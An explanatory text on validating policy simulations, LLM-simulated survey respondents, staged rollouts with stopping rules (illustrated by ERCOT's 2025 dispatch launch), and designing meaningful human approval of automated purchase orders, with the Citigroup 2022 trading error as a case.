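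The result depends on a rule the modeller wrote. If no more than 20 of the hospitals double their orders, the supplier can fill every order and there is no shortage. *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins* (2026) describes having to write such rules by hand as a bottleneck that limits agent-based models to areas where behaviour is already well understood.

These models are also hard to test on policies that nobody has tried. *COVID-Town* (2020), which models an epidemic and its economic effects, checked its policy scenarios only against broad findings, such as that early measures reduce deaths and that government spending limits economic losses. A model can predict the direction of both effects correctly and still be badly wrong about their size.

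The AI Economist (Stephan Zheng and colleagues, 2022) was an early attempt to do without hand-written rules. A few simulated workers gathered wood and stone, traded them and built houses for income. Each worker learned by trial and error what served it best, while a simulated government learned which income-tax rates gave the best mix of equality and output. In a simple version, the government found the tax that economic theory recommends. In the larger one, it did better than standard tax formulas, even though the workers learned to shift income between periods to pay less tax.

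The simulated workers avoided taxes, so the model included the kind of reaction Lucas had in mind. But they pursued rewards that the researchers had chosen, in a world with two raw materials, so the results are weak evidence of how real taxpayers would behave. The AI Economist now matters mainly as a forerunner, since researchers have begun to use language models as the workers.

A language model can play a person if the researcher gives it a profile and a situation. For example, the agency could describe the purchasing manager of a small hospital, ask what she would do after a late delivery, and repeat this for 200 different profiles. Nobody has to write rules for how these people behave, but the method assumes that the model's answers match what such people would do, including under policies that nobody has tried.

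### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that a program does the intended calculation, while validation means checking that the model is close enough to the real world for its purpose. If the agency's simulator adds up stock correctly but assumes that suppliers always deliver in four days, it may pass verification but fail validation.

Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, sets out four levels of evidence. The first requires that the equations are solved accurately and the results can be reproduced. The second requires sound comparisons within the model, and the third, parameters and behaviour that match observed data. The fourth requires conclusions that would still hold given politics, law and people who adapt. He applies these levels to a benchmark that compares a simulated planner with simulated markets, and concludes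 that the benchmark reaches the first level and part of the second.

### A simulated planner against simulated markets

The benchmark is a modern version of the dispute between Lange and Hayek. It generates fictional economies, each with 150 sectors, and in each one three systems try to meet people's needs.

The planner receives demand figures with an error of about 3%, along with data on how much of each sector's output the other sectors use, and calculates how much each sector should produce. In the ordinary market, 140 firms adjust their output while prices respond to shortages over ten rounds. The "meta-market" works the same way but with smoother prices and more hedging against shortages. A separate program, the judge, scores 11 kinds of harm, including unmet essential needs, inequality, corruption and violations of rights. It combines the scores into one loss, where lower is better,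 and repeats this with many different sets of weights.

| Mean loss | Planner | Meta-market | Ordinary market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training worlds | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Five holdout worlds | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.31 |

The planner won in every world under every set of weights. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 67% for the meta-market and 78% for the ordinary market. An automated search for conditions in which the planner would lose found none.

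Fernández Salguero then explains why these results do not show that planning is better. The program assigns its 140 firms to the 150 sectors at random, so about 59 sectors can be expected to have none. In the world he examined, 61 sectors (40.7%) had no firm, and none could enter later. These sectors received only small supplements from informal supply and hedging, whereas the planner set a production target for every sector. Empty sectors can explain only part of the result. If 41% of essential sectors had supplied nothing in the fuel crisis, that would account for little more than half of the ordinary market's unmet demand. The existing firms must also have produced far too little, and they could not invest in new capacity.

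The program also fixes the planner's rights violations at zero. The judge gives extra weight to rights, so the planner gets a perfect score on one of the most heavily weighted criteria whatever it does. The search for failures partly targeted these violations, which could not occur.

The holdout worlds, meant to test whether the results carry over to new conditions, were much like the training worlds. Four of the five types had appeared in training, and the fifth, the fuel crisis, differed mainly by having higher demand in about a tenth of the sectors. The planner won in all of another 100 worlds that Fernández Salguero ran, but the same program generated them, so they had the same bias.

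The planner also had a rule that raised essential supply towards 94% of demand where capacity allowed, and unmet essential demand was one of the judge's main criteria. The markets had no reserves, rationing or emergency purchasing. The fuel crisis test therefore compared a system that prioritised essential goods with two that did not.

Another flaw may have helped both the planner and the market. If making a tonne of steel uses up 0.2 tonnes of steel, mills that produce 100 tonnes can deliver only 80 to customers, but the judge counts all 100 and records no shortage. This makes the planner look better than it should, and also the market's firms, which produce goods without buying any inputs.

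All 44 of the program's automatic checks passed, but some could not fail because the code sets them to "true". For a fairer test, Fernández Salguero recommends giving both sides the same production limits, letting firms enter empty sectors, having an independent team design some of the test worlds, and using real data to set the parameters. He expects the planner would then win less often.

The program solved the production equations for 2,600 sectors in less than a hundredth of a second, so the arithmetic is no longer a serious obstacle to economic planning at that scale. The benchmark largely avoids Hayek's objection, which concerned the planner's knowledge, by giving the planner most of the facts.

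### How well simulated policies have matched real ones

The best way to validate a policy simulation is to record its forecast before seeing the outcome. Todd and Wolpin (2023) trace this approach to David Wise, who in 1985 used an experiment that gave rent subsidies to randomly chosen families. He built his model using only families without the subsidy, forecast the subsidy's effect, and compared the forecast with what happened to the families that received it. Other researchers began following his example about two decades later.

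One of the clearest successes concerns PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that paid families to keep their children in school. In *Assessing the Impact of a School Subsidy Program in Mexico*, Wolpin and Todd (2006) estimated a model of parents' decisions about schooling and family size using only data from before the programme began. No family in the data had received a subsidy, so Wolpin and Todd relied on differences in children's wages. A child who goes to school gives up a wage, and a subsidy offsets that loss, so families' responses to different wages indicate how they would respond to a subsidy. The model's predictions were close to the results of the programme's experiment.

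The agency can look for a similar substitute. If suppliers already charge more per box on small orders than on large ones, the difference suggests how prices would change if every order shrank.

*Demand Modeling, Forecasting, and Counterfactuals, Part I* (2014) cites a less successful case, a study of airline mergers in which structural simulations predicted later ticket prices poorly. It also notes that economists have rarely compared such forecasts with what happened after a policy changed. One success and one failure are too few to establish how reliable the method is in general.

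Forecasts can also be too optimistic because the simulation leaves out complications of the real policy. *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) compares 24 advance models of carbon pricing with later measurements, and 21 of them were more optimistic than three empirical studies. According to the paper, advance models usually assume an optimal policy in a market whose only flaw is climate change. Real policies have exemptions and delays. The agency would make the same mistake if it assumed that every hospital adopted the 20-day rule on the first day.

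### Comparing simulated people with real ones

Language models are good at predicting which of several messages or policies will have more effect, but they tend to overestimate the size of the effect. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 119,330 participants in total. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones, and were about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of human judges. This was also true of studies that had not been published when the model's training data ended, so the model was not just recalling results. But the predicted effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology who reviewed the study.

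Models newer than GPT-4 have the same tendency. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models on six surveys of American households. One question asked what share of a permanent 10% rise in income a household would spend or donate. The median household said 5%, while three leading models predicted 30% to 40%. A government that relied on these models could greatly overestimate how much a permanent tax cut would boost spending, although the survey recorded what people said they would do, not what they did.

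On questions about responses to policies and economic shocks, the best model, Fable 5.1, had a 13.6% smaller numerical error than a forecast of no change. A conventional statistical program trained on each task did better overall, but it needs data on past responses, which do not exist for a truly new policy.

Exaggeration matters most when a policy has no effect. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) tested a specialised model, Chiron, and four general ones on 15 studies that Chiron had not seen in training. Chiron identified 14 comparisons in which people had shown no effect, while the general models identified between two and five. Chiron's developers ran this test, so the result needs independent confirmation. But an agency that used a general model to screen ten rules that had no effect would probably conclude that several of them worked.

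A simulation can predict people's answers fairly accurately and still be badly wrong about the effect of a change. Suppose 50% of real hospital managers favour a rule, and 52% do after reading a leaflet. If a simulation gives 48% and 56%, each figure is within four points of the truth, but the simulated effect of the leaflet is eight points instead of two.

A language model can predict people's answers realistically and still misestimate how a change would affect those answers. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (Li and Ji, 2026) reports this problem in data from 59,508 people in 62 countries who took part in an experiment on how messages affect climate attitudes. Three language models predicted individual answers almost as well as two simple statistical models, but their errors in estimating the messages' effects were about twice as large. Choosing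 the instructions that produced the most realistic answers increased these errors in eight of nine cases.

Part of the problem was that the simulated people were too consistent. Belief in climate change correlated only weakly with taking action among real participants (0.11), but more strongly in the simulation (0.39). The study's models were small and are now old, so newer ones may make smaller errors, but with any model, giving realistic answers is different from predicting effects accurately.

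Simulated people also vary less than real people. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with simulated copies of themselves on a questionnaire about how they make decisions. The average scores on one scale were almost identical, but the copies' scores varied about a fifth less. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports a similar drift towards an "average persona". *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (Jia and Sharma, 2026) found that simulated respondents did worst on subjective questions and rare answers.

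This would leave the agency with too little stock. Suppose a hospital uses an average of 100 boxes of gloves a week, with a standard deviation of 20, and keeps 140. If use is normally distributed, it runs short in about 2.3% of weeks. A simulation that understates the standard deviation by a fifth would suggest keeping only 132 boxes for the same shortage rate, and the hospital would run short in about 5.5% of weeks.

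*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that groups of language models could also match the overall outcome of a cooperation experiment without matching how individuals behaved. The Lucas critique applies here too, because a simulation that matches the outcome under the old rules may not do so under new ones if it gets individual behaviour wrong.

Asking a language model directly to predict an outcome may work better than having it simulate the people involved. *Bias Cascade* (2026) reports that simulations failed to reproduce results that the same models predicted when asked. Giving a model its own prediction before the simulation did not significantly improve the outcome, and small changes in wording altered the results considerably.

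Calibrating the simulation against real behaviour can reduce the exaggeration. Hut and Masoero (2026), in *Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?*, compared simulated customers with 67 real marketing tests at a large online retailer, each of which showed some customers a new banner and others the old one. The simulation led to the same decision as the real test (launch, reject or leave open) in 41% of cases, compared with 33% expected by chance.

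The researchers then simulated the period before the test, when everyone saw the old banner, and compared the result with what customers had actually done. They used the difference to calculate a correction, which reduced the squared error of the predicted effects by a factor of about 77 on 16 of the tests. This does not show that the simulation can pick the better banner. Most of the real effects were small, so a correction that pushed every forecast towards zero would also have reduced the error a great deal.

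Simulated people are therefore most useful to the agency for suggesting reactions its staff have overlooked. A language model asked to play a supplier facing smaller orders might propose a minimum order, a delivery charge or fewer delivery days. The agency can then estimate the size of each reaction from contracts and costs, or ask a few real suppliers. Bickley points out that in the study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, combined forecasts from the model and from people were more accurate than either alone.

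### A procedure for the stock rule

The agency can test the 20-day rule in six steps.

1. Write the acceptance conditions before running anything. The agency sets three: in an ordinary year, no hospital falls below ten days' stock of an essential product; no hospital runs out in a crisis that it would have survived with 30 days' stock; and the rule saves money at the highest price rise that the agency considers plausible. Someone outside the purchasing department keeps the signed list, so that nobody can relax a condition after seeing the results.

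2. Check the simulator. The agency first simulates last year with the old 30-day rule. If the simulator produces 50 shortages and the hospitals had 12, the agency must correct it before going further. It also tests a rule that should fail, such as two days' stock when deliveries take four. If this rule passes, the conditions are as empty as the checks in Fernández Salguero's benchmark that were always true.

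3. Run ordinary scenarios, such as a bad flu season, a 3% rise in demand or the loss of one supplier. The agency should include some in which hospitals adopt the rule late or only in part.

4. Run stress cases. In an epidemic that triples use, 30 days' stock lasts ten days and 20 days' stock lasts just under seven. If deliveries still take four days, hospitals cope under either rule. If they take seven, hospitals with 20 days' stock run out and those with 30 do not, so the new rule fails the second condition.

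5. Search for failures that nobody thought of. A program varies demand, delivery times, prices and errors in the data, and keeps the combinations that do the most harm. Fernández Salguero's search took only 18 steps for each type of world, across ten kinds of disruption. Merely trying a low and a high value of each in every combination would take 1,024 runs. He recommends several search methods with several starting points, and looking for single disasters as well as high average losses. If one hospital of 200 has nothing and the others have everything they need, the average supply is still 99.5%.

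6. Vary the uncertain assumptions over their plausible range, and find out which of them change the decision. For the stock rule, the price that suppliers charge is the most important:

| Price rise | Extra cost a year | Net result a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.0 million euros saved |
| 0.3% | 2.2 million | 0.2 million lost |
| 0.6% | 4.4 million | 2.4 million lost |
| 1% | 7.3 million | 5.3 million lost |

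The rule saves money only if prices rise by less than about 0.27%. The agency estimated that prices would rise by 0.6% if suppliers passed on the full cost of the extra deliveries, so the rule fails the third condition as well.

Given these failures, the agency could instead keep 30 days' stock of essential products, cut the rest to 20 days, and combine several products in each delivery so that trips stay at 400 a day. If the other products make up 60% of spending, this would free 12 million euros and save 1.2 million a year.

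The new version has to meet the same conditions, but the agency should add stress cases that the purchasing department has not seen, since its staff designed the revision around the old ones. If the new version passes, the agency should file the forecast, including the expected prices and delivery times, and try the rule at a few hospitals. *Evaluating Ex Ante Counterfactual Predictions Using Ex Post Causal Inference* (2018) describes a way to score recommendation methods using the results of later experiments. By comparing its own filed forecasts with the outcomes, the agency could learn which of its simulations are reliable.

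## Introducing a change in stages

Suppose the medical-supplies agency's revised stock rule, which cuts stock to 20 days for non-essential products only, has passed its simulations. A simulation contains only what its builders thought to include, so the agency should bring in the rule gradually. Before each stage, it should write down what must be true for the stage to start and what would stop it.

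### Four stages

In shadow running, the new version of the planner works on live data, but its decisions take no effect. At the agency, it reads each morning's stock figures and writes its proposed orders to a log. Simulations usually run on clean records, while live data can arrive late, with gaps, or in a format that changed overnight. Shadow running shows whether the planner can handle these problems and finish in time.

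A shadow run cannot show how the new rule works once it is in force. The shadow planner's target is 20 days' stock of bandages, but the old planner still places the real orders and tops the stock up to 30 days. Each morning the stock is above the shadow planner's target, so the shadow planner orders none. It could run like this for a year without ever having to decide when to reorder.

Parallel running with reconciliation goes further. Both versions do the whole job, down to the payments, and staff explain every difference while the old version's results remain official. The agency should first give the new software the old rule, since the two sets of orders should then match exactly. Any difference is a fault in one of the versions, sometimes the old one. The agency then gives the new software the new rule and checks that only the expected differences appear. If 20 of the 400 daily orders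 differ and each takes three minutes to explain, staff spend an hour a day on explanations.

In a small pilot, the new version places real orders for 20 of the 200 hospitals, so people can now react to it. A storekeeper may exaggerate requests to be safe, or a ward may start keeping its own unrecorded supply. Wider release then extends the new version to the other hospitals in steps and reveals effects that depend on scale, such as changes in suppliers' prices.

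| Stage | Start when | Stop when |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running, four weeks | The rule has passed simulation, and the new planner has no means of placing orders | It misses the daily deadline twice, or proposes an order above a limit |
| Parallel running, four weeks | No missed deadline in the last two weeks | Staff cannot explain a difference within two days |
| Pilot, 20 hospitals | Staff have explained every difference, and can restore the old rule within a day | The pilot hospitals record 30 shortages in four weeks, or any hospital runs out of an essential drug |
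| Wider release, 60 hospitals at a time | The previous group met its conditions | A group records 77 shortages in four weeks, or late deliveries double |

### The Texas grid's new dispatch program

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, went through similar stages before it replaced its dispatch program on 5 December 2025. The old program decided how much each power station should produce, but ERCOT had already chosen the day before which stations would hold back capacity as a reserve. The new program decides both every five minutes, based on whether each megawatt is worth more as energy or as reserve (Drake, 2026, *Real-Time Co-optimization Plus Batteries (RTC+B) Program*).

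In the earlier example of a city that needs 400 megawatts, a congested line limited the cheap plant A to 250 megawatts and raised the cost from $11,000 to $12,500 an hour. Under the old program, a promise to keep 50 of A's 300 megawatts in reserve had the same effect. The new program can move the reserve to the more expensive plant B and avoid the extra cost. On launch day, ERCOT (2025) projected that the new program would save the market more than $1 billion a year.

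The companies that represent power stations and batteries in the market, which ERCOT calls scheduling entities, also had to change their systems. ERCOT's *Market Trials and Transition Planning Document* (2024) set out their tasks and the completion goal for each stage.

| Trial | What the companies did | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Market submissions | Sent offers in the new format to a trial system | 95% of companies succeed |
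| Data signals | Added the new signals from their plants | 98% |
| Following signals | Followed the new instructions one company at a time, with some of their plants | 98% |
| Open loop | Sent realistic offers and live data to the new program, and watched its instructions without following them | 100% |
| Closed loop | Followed the new program's instructions with real plants | 100%; ERCOT controls the grid's frequency and finds no risk to reliability |

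The first trials began on 5 May 2025, followed by the open-loop trial, a form of shadow running, on 7 July and the closed-loop stage on 2 September. ERCOT published a weekly scorecard for each company.

Most of these goals measured how many companies took part successfully, and a company that fell short could continue if it had a plan to catch up. Only the closed-loop stage had conditions about how the grid performed, and the trials plan gave no numbers for them. A stricter plan would have stated in advance how far the frequency could deviate before the test ended.

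ERCOT could not run a pilot on a tenth of the power stations, because one program has to balance the whole grid, so it limited the test's duration instead. On 11 September the new program controlled the grid from 10:30 to 12:30. Yes Energy, which sells power-market data, puts participation among the scheduling entities at 100%. ERCOT (2025) scheduled the switch to the new program and the switch back between 9:00 and 13:00, with the companies on a conference call throughout. In its September report, ERCOT (2025) concluded that the new system could run the whole grid but that work remained. It planned a second test so that it and the companies could tune their systems further.

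That test ran from 10:35 to 12:35 on 30 October. In *Real-Time Co-optimization Update*, a presentation to ERCOT's board, Mereness (2025) reports better frequency control than in September, better performance by the companies and no new issues.

For both tests, ERCOT planned to coordinate the companies' offers so that the old and new programs would give nearly identical instructions. This reduced the danger to the grid, but the tests therefore provided little evidence of how the new program would change prices or behaviour. Both tests took place in the late morning and together lasted four hours. The new program did not control the grid in the evening, when other plants have to replace falling solar output, until after the launch.

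In April, ERCOT (2025) had told the companies that the required trials would finish by the end of October, so that it could confirm the launch date by 5 November. It did so on that day, six days after the second test. ERCOT (2025) noted in November that companies without power stations had taken little or no part in the optional trials of the day-ahead market, in which companies trade power for the following day.

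Returning to the old program would have been easy before midnight on 4 December and much harder afterwards. ERCOT's *RTC+B* (2025), the final notice before the launch, required companies to enter plans and trades into both the old and the new system during the changeover, so that the old one had data in case ERCOT needed it. The notice does not mention returning to the old program after the switch. A return would probably have been slow, because the old program treated each battery as two devices, a generator and a consumer, and the new one treats it as one. If the new program fails, procedures that ERCOT (2025) issued on 4 December make a control-room operator responsible for manually keeping generation matched to demand.

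### What happened after the launch

The switch itself went well. According to Mereness, moving the data signals of all 95 companies took less than five minutes. Redirecting their market submissions took almost two hours, but the double entry covered the delay. In the first 48 hours two generating units failed, and the grid recovered within 15 minutes each time. On the second afternoon wind and solar output fell below forecast, and ERCOT called on 1,415 megawatts of reserve for an hour and a half. The grid's average score for frequency control was 184, on a scale where 200 is perfect and the national standard requires an annual average of at least 100.

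The first day-ahead market produced a pricing error of about a dollar per megawatt-hour, which ERCOT's price-checking tools caught and staff fixed the next day. The error was small compared with the billions of dollars in dispute after the February 2021 winter storm. Trials had been optional for this part of the market, and fuller participation might have exposed the error earlier, though Mereness's account does not show that it would have. ERCOT also identified five breaches of its own market rules to report to the state regulator, and on 19 December it corrected earlier notices about which rule changes had taken effect.

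Participants also behaved differently once real money was at stake. Grid Status' *RTC+B, 60 Days Later in ERCOT* (2026), an analysis by a data company, found that battery owners raised their offer prices for every kind of reserve on launch day. They probably feared that if a fault in the new system made energy prices jump, they would miss out because their batteries were committed to reserve. Gas turbines therefore won a larger share of one type of reserve. The open-loop trials couldn't have predicted this, because their results weren't binding and owners had no such risk to include in their prices.

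In 2026 most of the reported faults concerned data. ERCOT had to issue several corrections to its detailed market data for December. The launch had also changed what ERCOT counts as demand. Its real-time figures no longer include the power that batteries draw when they charge, which averaged 900 to 1,000 megawatts by October 2025. Anyone who forecast demand from the old figures without knowing this would have seen a false drop. Grid Status thought many users had missed the change.

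In March, Drake reported that the new program was bringing the expected benefits, with fewer transmission lines limiting the dispatch than in November, before the launch. That comparison is weak because weather and demand also changed after November. Drake gives no figure for savings. By then, ERCOT had changed the mathematical model that finds the cheapest dispatch and made the program search closer to the true optimum before stopping. It still planned to review the price caps and how it values reserves.

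### When a pilot should stop

The agency can write a more exact stopping rule than ERCOT did, because it can count shortages. A shortage here means any listed product that a ward asks for and the storeroom lacks, which is far more common than running out of an essential drug. Suppose the 20 pilot hospitals normally have 20 shortages in four weeks. Even if the new rule is harmless, the count will vary from month to month. If shortages occur independently of each other, the chance of exactly k shortages when m are expected is:

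e^(−m) × m^k / k!

Adding up these chances for every k from 30 upwards gives the chance that the pilot reaches 30 and stops.

| True effect of the rule | Expected shortages | Chance that the pilot stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 2% |
| 25% more shortages | 25 | 18% |
| 50% more | 30 | 52% |
| Twice as many | 40 | 96% |

A threshold of 30 therefore rarely stops a harmless rule and nearly always stops one that doubles shortages. But a pilot that is not stopped is poor evidence that the rule is safe. If the rule raised shortages by 25%, the pilot would miss the increase more than four times out of five, and the full network would have about 650 extra shortages a year. To catch a 25% increase 95% of the time, with the same 2% risk of a false alarm, the 20 hospitals would need to run the pilot for about 48 weeks.

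Shortening the pilot to one week makes it much less likely to detect a real increase in shortages. Five shortages are expected in a week. If the agency stops at 10, the false-alarm rate is 3%, but it catches a doubling only 54% of the time. Applying the same threshold each week for four weeks raises the chance of catching a doubling to 96%, and catches it sooner, but the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 12% because each check can produce one.

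A compromise is to use a very strict threshold early on. If the agency stops at 13 shortages in the first week, it will stop a harmless rule 0.2% of the time and a rule that triples shortages 73% of the time. The limit of 30 still applies at the end.

The agency also needs a condition for extending the rule, separate from the one for stopping. It could extend the rule if the count is 24 or lower, stop if it is 30 or more, and run the pilot for another four weeks if it falls in between. A harmless rule would then have an 84% chance of passing at the first attempt. A rule that raised shortages by half would have a 16% chance, compared with 48% if any count below 30 were enough to pass.

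These figures depend on some assumptions that the agency should check:

- Shortages may come in clusters. If one late lorry always causes two shortages, the count reaches 30 by chance about 8% of the time, and the threshold has to be higher.
- The normal figure of 20 may be out of date. A flu outbreak that raises shortages by half everywhere would bring the pilot to 30 even if the new rule had no effect. The other 180 hospitals, which would normally have 180 shortages, show whether this has happened. If they have 270, the pilot's 30 is normal.
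- Hospitals start the pilot with 30 days' stock, so they spend the first ten days using up the surplus. If the count includes those days, the chance of catching a doubling falls from 96% to about 71%. The count should start on day 11.

Releasing the change to more hospitals makes the test more sensitive. In a group of 60 hospitals, with 60 shortages expected, a threshold of 77 shortages has the same 2% risk of a false alarm but detects a 50% increase more than 90% of the time.

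### Why a successful pilot can mislead

Comparing a pilot group with everyone else works only if the rule affects nobody outside the group. Suppose the new rule raises shortages at the 20 pilot hospitals from 20 to 40, but their storekeepers cover 15 of them by borrowing from neighbouring hospitals. The agency records only 25 shortages and continues the pilot. The neighbours run short more often, which makes the pilot group look even better by comparison. The agency could avoid much of this by recording loans as shortages, and by choosing whole regions for the pilot so that most lending happens inside it.

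A French experiment, which Bruno Crépon, Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, measured such a spillover. Private agencies gave intensive help to young graduates who had been out of work for at least six months. The researchers randomly chose which job seekers to offer help, and randomly varied the share who got an offer across 235 local areas, from none to all. After eight months, those with an offer were more likely to have a stable job than those without. But the gain faded with time, and part of it came at the expense of job seekers without an offer, especially where jobs were scarce. The researchers concluded that the programme had very little net benefit.

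A simple pilot would have missed this displacement. Suppose a pilot compares 100 participants with 100 non-participants, and 50 in each group would find work without the programme. If the programme helps five participants into jobs that five non-participants would otherwise have got, 55 participants and 45 non-participants find work. The pilot would show a gain of ten percentage points, although the number of people in work has not changed. The researchers varied the share of people offered help in each area, so they could compare non-participants in areas with the programme to people in areas without it.

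Small pilots also leave prices almost unchanged. The agency's rule is worth 1.2 million euros a year, and a price rise of 0.16% would cancel that. Over four weeks the pilot hospitals spend about 5.6 million euros, so a rise of that size would cost them roughly 9,000 euros, too little to notice among normal price changes. Suppliers might not raise prices until they know that all 200 hospitals have changed their orders.

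Some effects of scale come from the agency's own safeguards. When a hospital switches to the new rule, it orders no non-essential products for ten days. If all 200 hospitals switched on the same day, a supplier of those products would receive no orders for a week, then just over half its normal orders, then the normal amount. The agency's 25% limit on weekly growth in a supplier's orders would block the recovery. The dip in the pilot is too small to trigger the limit, so the pilot would not reveal this problem. If 60 hospitals switch together, the supplier's orders fall to 70% of normal and rise to 87% the next week, which is just within the limit. This is one reason to release the rule in groups of 60.

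Slow harms may appear only after the pilot has ended. Suppliers may renegotiate contracts once a year, and a wholesaler that loses business may take months to close a local depot. The agency could keep the last group of 60 hospitals on the old rule for a year as a comparison, which would also reveal increases in shortages too small for the pilot to detect. The wait would delay 30% of the savings, or 360,000 euros.

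### Who bears the risk first

A pilot reduces the total harm but concentrates it in the pilot hospitals. Suppose the new rule doubles shortages. The 20 pilot hospitals would reach 30 shortages after about three weeks, 15 more than normal, or 0.75 extra per hospital. If all 200 hospitals had switched at once, the agency could have spotted the problem within a week, after 50 extra shortages, or 0.25 per hospital. The pilot prevents 35 shortages but triples the average harm per pilot hospital compared with a general launch.

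The agency gains from what the pilot hospitals find out, so it should pay for their protection. It could move their surplus stock, worth 1.2 million euros, to a nearby depot. Whenever a hospital had to draw on the depot, the agency would count a shortage, but the patients would still get their supplies. Keeping this stock for six weeks would cost about 14,000 euros, plus transport. Moving the stock would also bring the hospitals down to 20 days' stock immediately, so the agency could start counting shortages on the first day.

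ERCOT's trials plan protected companies in a similar way during the closed-loop tests. It waived the usual charge for deviating from the old program's instructions, settled payments under the old system, and let companies dispute the result if following the new program had cost them money. Companies whose plants could not follow the new instructions could ask for an exception beforehand.

Choosing participants is harder. Officials like to start with easy cases, which limits both the harm and what they learn. The UK began Universal Credit in 2013 in one town, with claims from single unemployed people without children. That spared families from early mistakes, but officials could learn little from the trial about working parents, such as the mothers who later went to court over early paydays. If the agency leaves remote hospitals out of its pilot because a shortage there would be dangerous,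 it should not treat the result as evidence about them. Those hospitals need their own stage, with the depot close by.

Volunteers are a poor sample, since well-run hospitals are more likely to come forward. Random selection is fairer and gives a better test, provided that hospitals with a good reason can refuse. Managers can agree to take part, but patients usually have no say, so the agency should at least publish the list of pilot hospitals, the conditions for stopping the pilot and the number of shortages each week. It should also record which hospitals have gone first, so that the same few, perhaps those with the most cooperative managers, don't end up testing every new rule.

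## Obtaining human approval that is more than a formality

Some of the medical-supplies agency's orders must wait for a person's approval. Suppose the planner proposes to buy 20,000 ventilator filters for 400,000 euros from a seller who takes no returns. If the approver glances at the total and clicks "OK", the approval delays the order and adds a signature without protecting the agency.

### From request to payment

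An order needs approval if the mandate lists its type, it exceeds a limit, or it fails the checking model's test. The limit service, not the planner, should apply these rules, and it should add up related orders so that the planner cannot avoid review by splitting a purchase. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends matching oversight to the stakes, with people approving individual decisions above a set value or about vulnerable groups and monitoring the rest for exceptions.

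For each type and size of decision, the mandate should name an approver and a deputy. At the agency, a senior buyer can approve orders of up to 100,000 euros, and the finance director decides on anything larger. The approver should not report to the person who wants the purchase. Refusing should take no more effort than approving, because tired staff are likely to approve if a refusal requires a two-page form and an approval takes one click.

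The approver should make her own estimate before she sees the planner's answer. For the filters, the page first gives the facts: hospitals use 1,000 a week, have 4,000 in stock, and must manage for 16 weeks until the next contract. The finance director calculates that they need 12,000 more and records that figure. The page then shows the planner's 20,000, the checking model's estimate, the cost of refusing, and a reminder that the seller takes no returns. She now knows to ask about the extra 8,000 filters, which are worth 160,000 euros.

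The procedure also has to cover what happens when nobody answers. The offer arrives at 9:00 and expires at 9:00 the next day. The office closes at 17:00 and a review takes two hours, so the review has to start by 15:00. If the finance director hasn't opened the request by noon, it goes to her deputy. If neither has decided by 17:00, the request has to count as refused, because otherwise orders would go through unreviewed whenever both were busy. For an essential drug, where a refusal could also do harm, the planner can meanwhile place a small order of a size fixed in advance, such as a week's normal use.

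Finally, the approval must cover only this purchase. PYMNTS, a payments news site, reports that finance chiefs are moving approval outside AI agents and tying it to the exact amount, recipient and account. At the agency, the limit service stores a record of the supplier, product, quantity, price, bank account and expiry time, and builds the approver's page from that record. When she approves, the service calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the record changes. The payment system recalculates the fingerprint from the payment it is about to make and pays only if the two match, so changing even one digit of the account number blocks the payment. The system then marks the approval as used, so that a duplicate request cannot trigger a second payment of 400,000 euros.

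### Citigroup's mistaken trade

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

The trader checked the order's value in only one field, which normally showed the number of units multiplied by the previous day's price. The data feed was down, so the software used a price of minus 1, and the field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

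A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling; reading them all would have taken 40 screens. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises large banks, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks that no trader could override. The trader dismissed the other 646 with one click. A last box asked the trader to confirm a sale of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

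| What happened to the basket | Share orders | Value in dollars |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | 444 billion |
| Hard blocks on single orders stopped part of it | 58 | 248 billion |
| Missing data and closed markets stopped more | 7 | 7 billion |
| Automatic controls suspended orders during trading | 242 | 163 billion |
| Nothing stopped the rest | 42 | 24.6 billion |

The trading algorithm was spreading the sale over the day, so only $1.4 billion of shares had sold when the trader cancelled the order, 14 minutes after sending it. A main European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

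Nobody responsible for monitoring the trades stopped them. It was a bank holiday, and the team in charge had handed over to another desk eight minutes before the order. That desk did not act on 284 alerts about very large orders. A separate risk team's software had filtered out most of the alerts. The risk team emailed the desk 20 minutes after the cancellation, got no reply, and followed up four hours later. The trader found the mistake in a different system, which showed a large and growing negative position instead of a positive one.

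A hard block on the total value of a basket would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk got one only after the accident. The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in total, after a 30% discount for settling. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018.

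The trader approved the order twice, and no one else approved it. The agency's filter page should therefore show the total first, and should not open if the system cannot calculate it.

### How well people review automated advice

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) surveys 41 policies that require such oversight. It argues that people are unable to do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make matters worse by giving false security and letting agencies and vendors blame the reviewer for a faulty algorithm. Green would make an agency show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public reviews and approves the algorithm's use.

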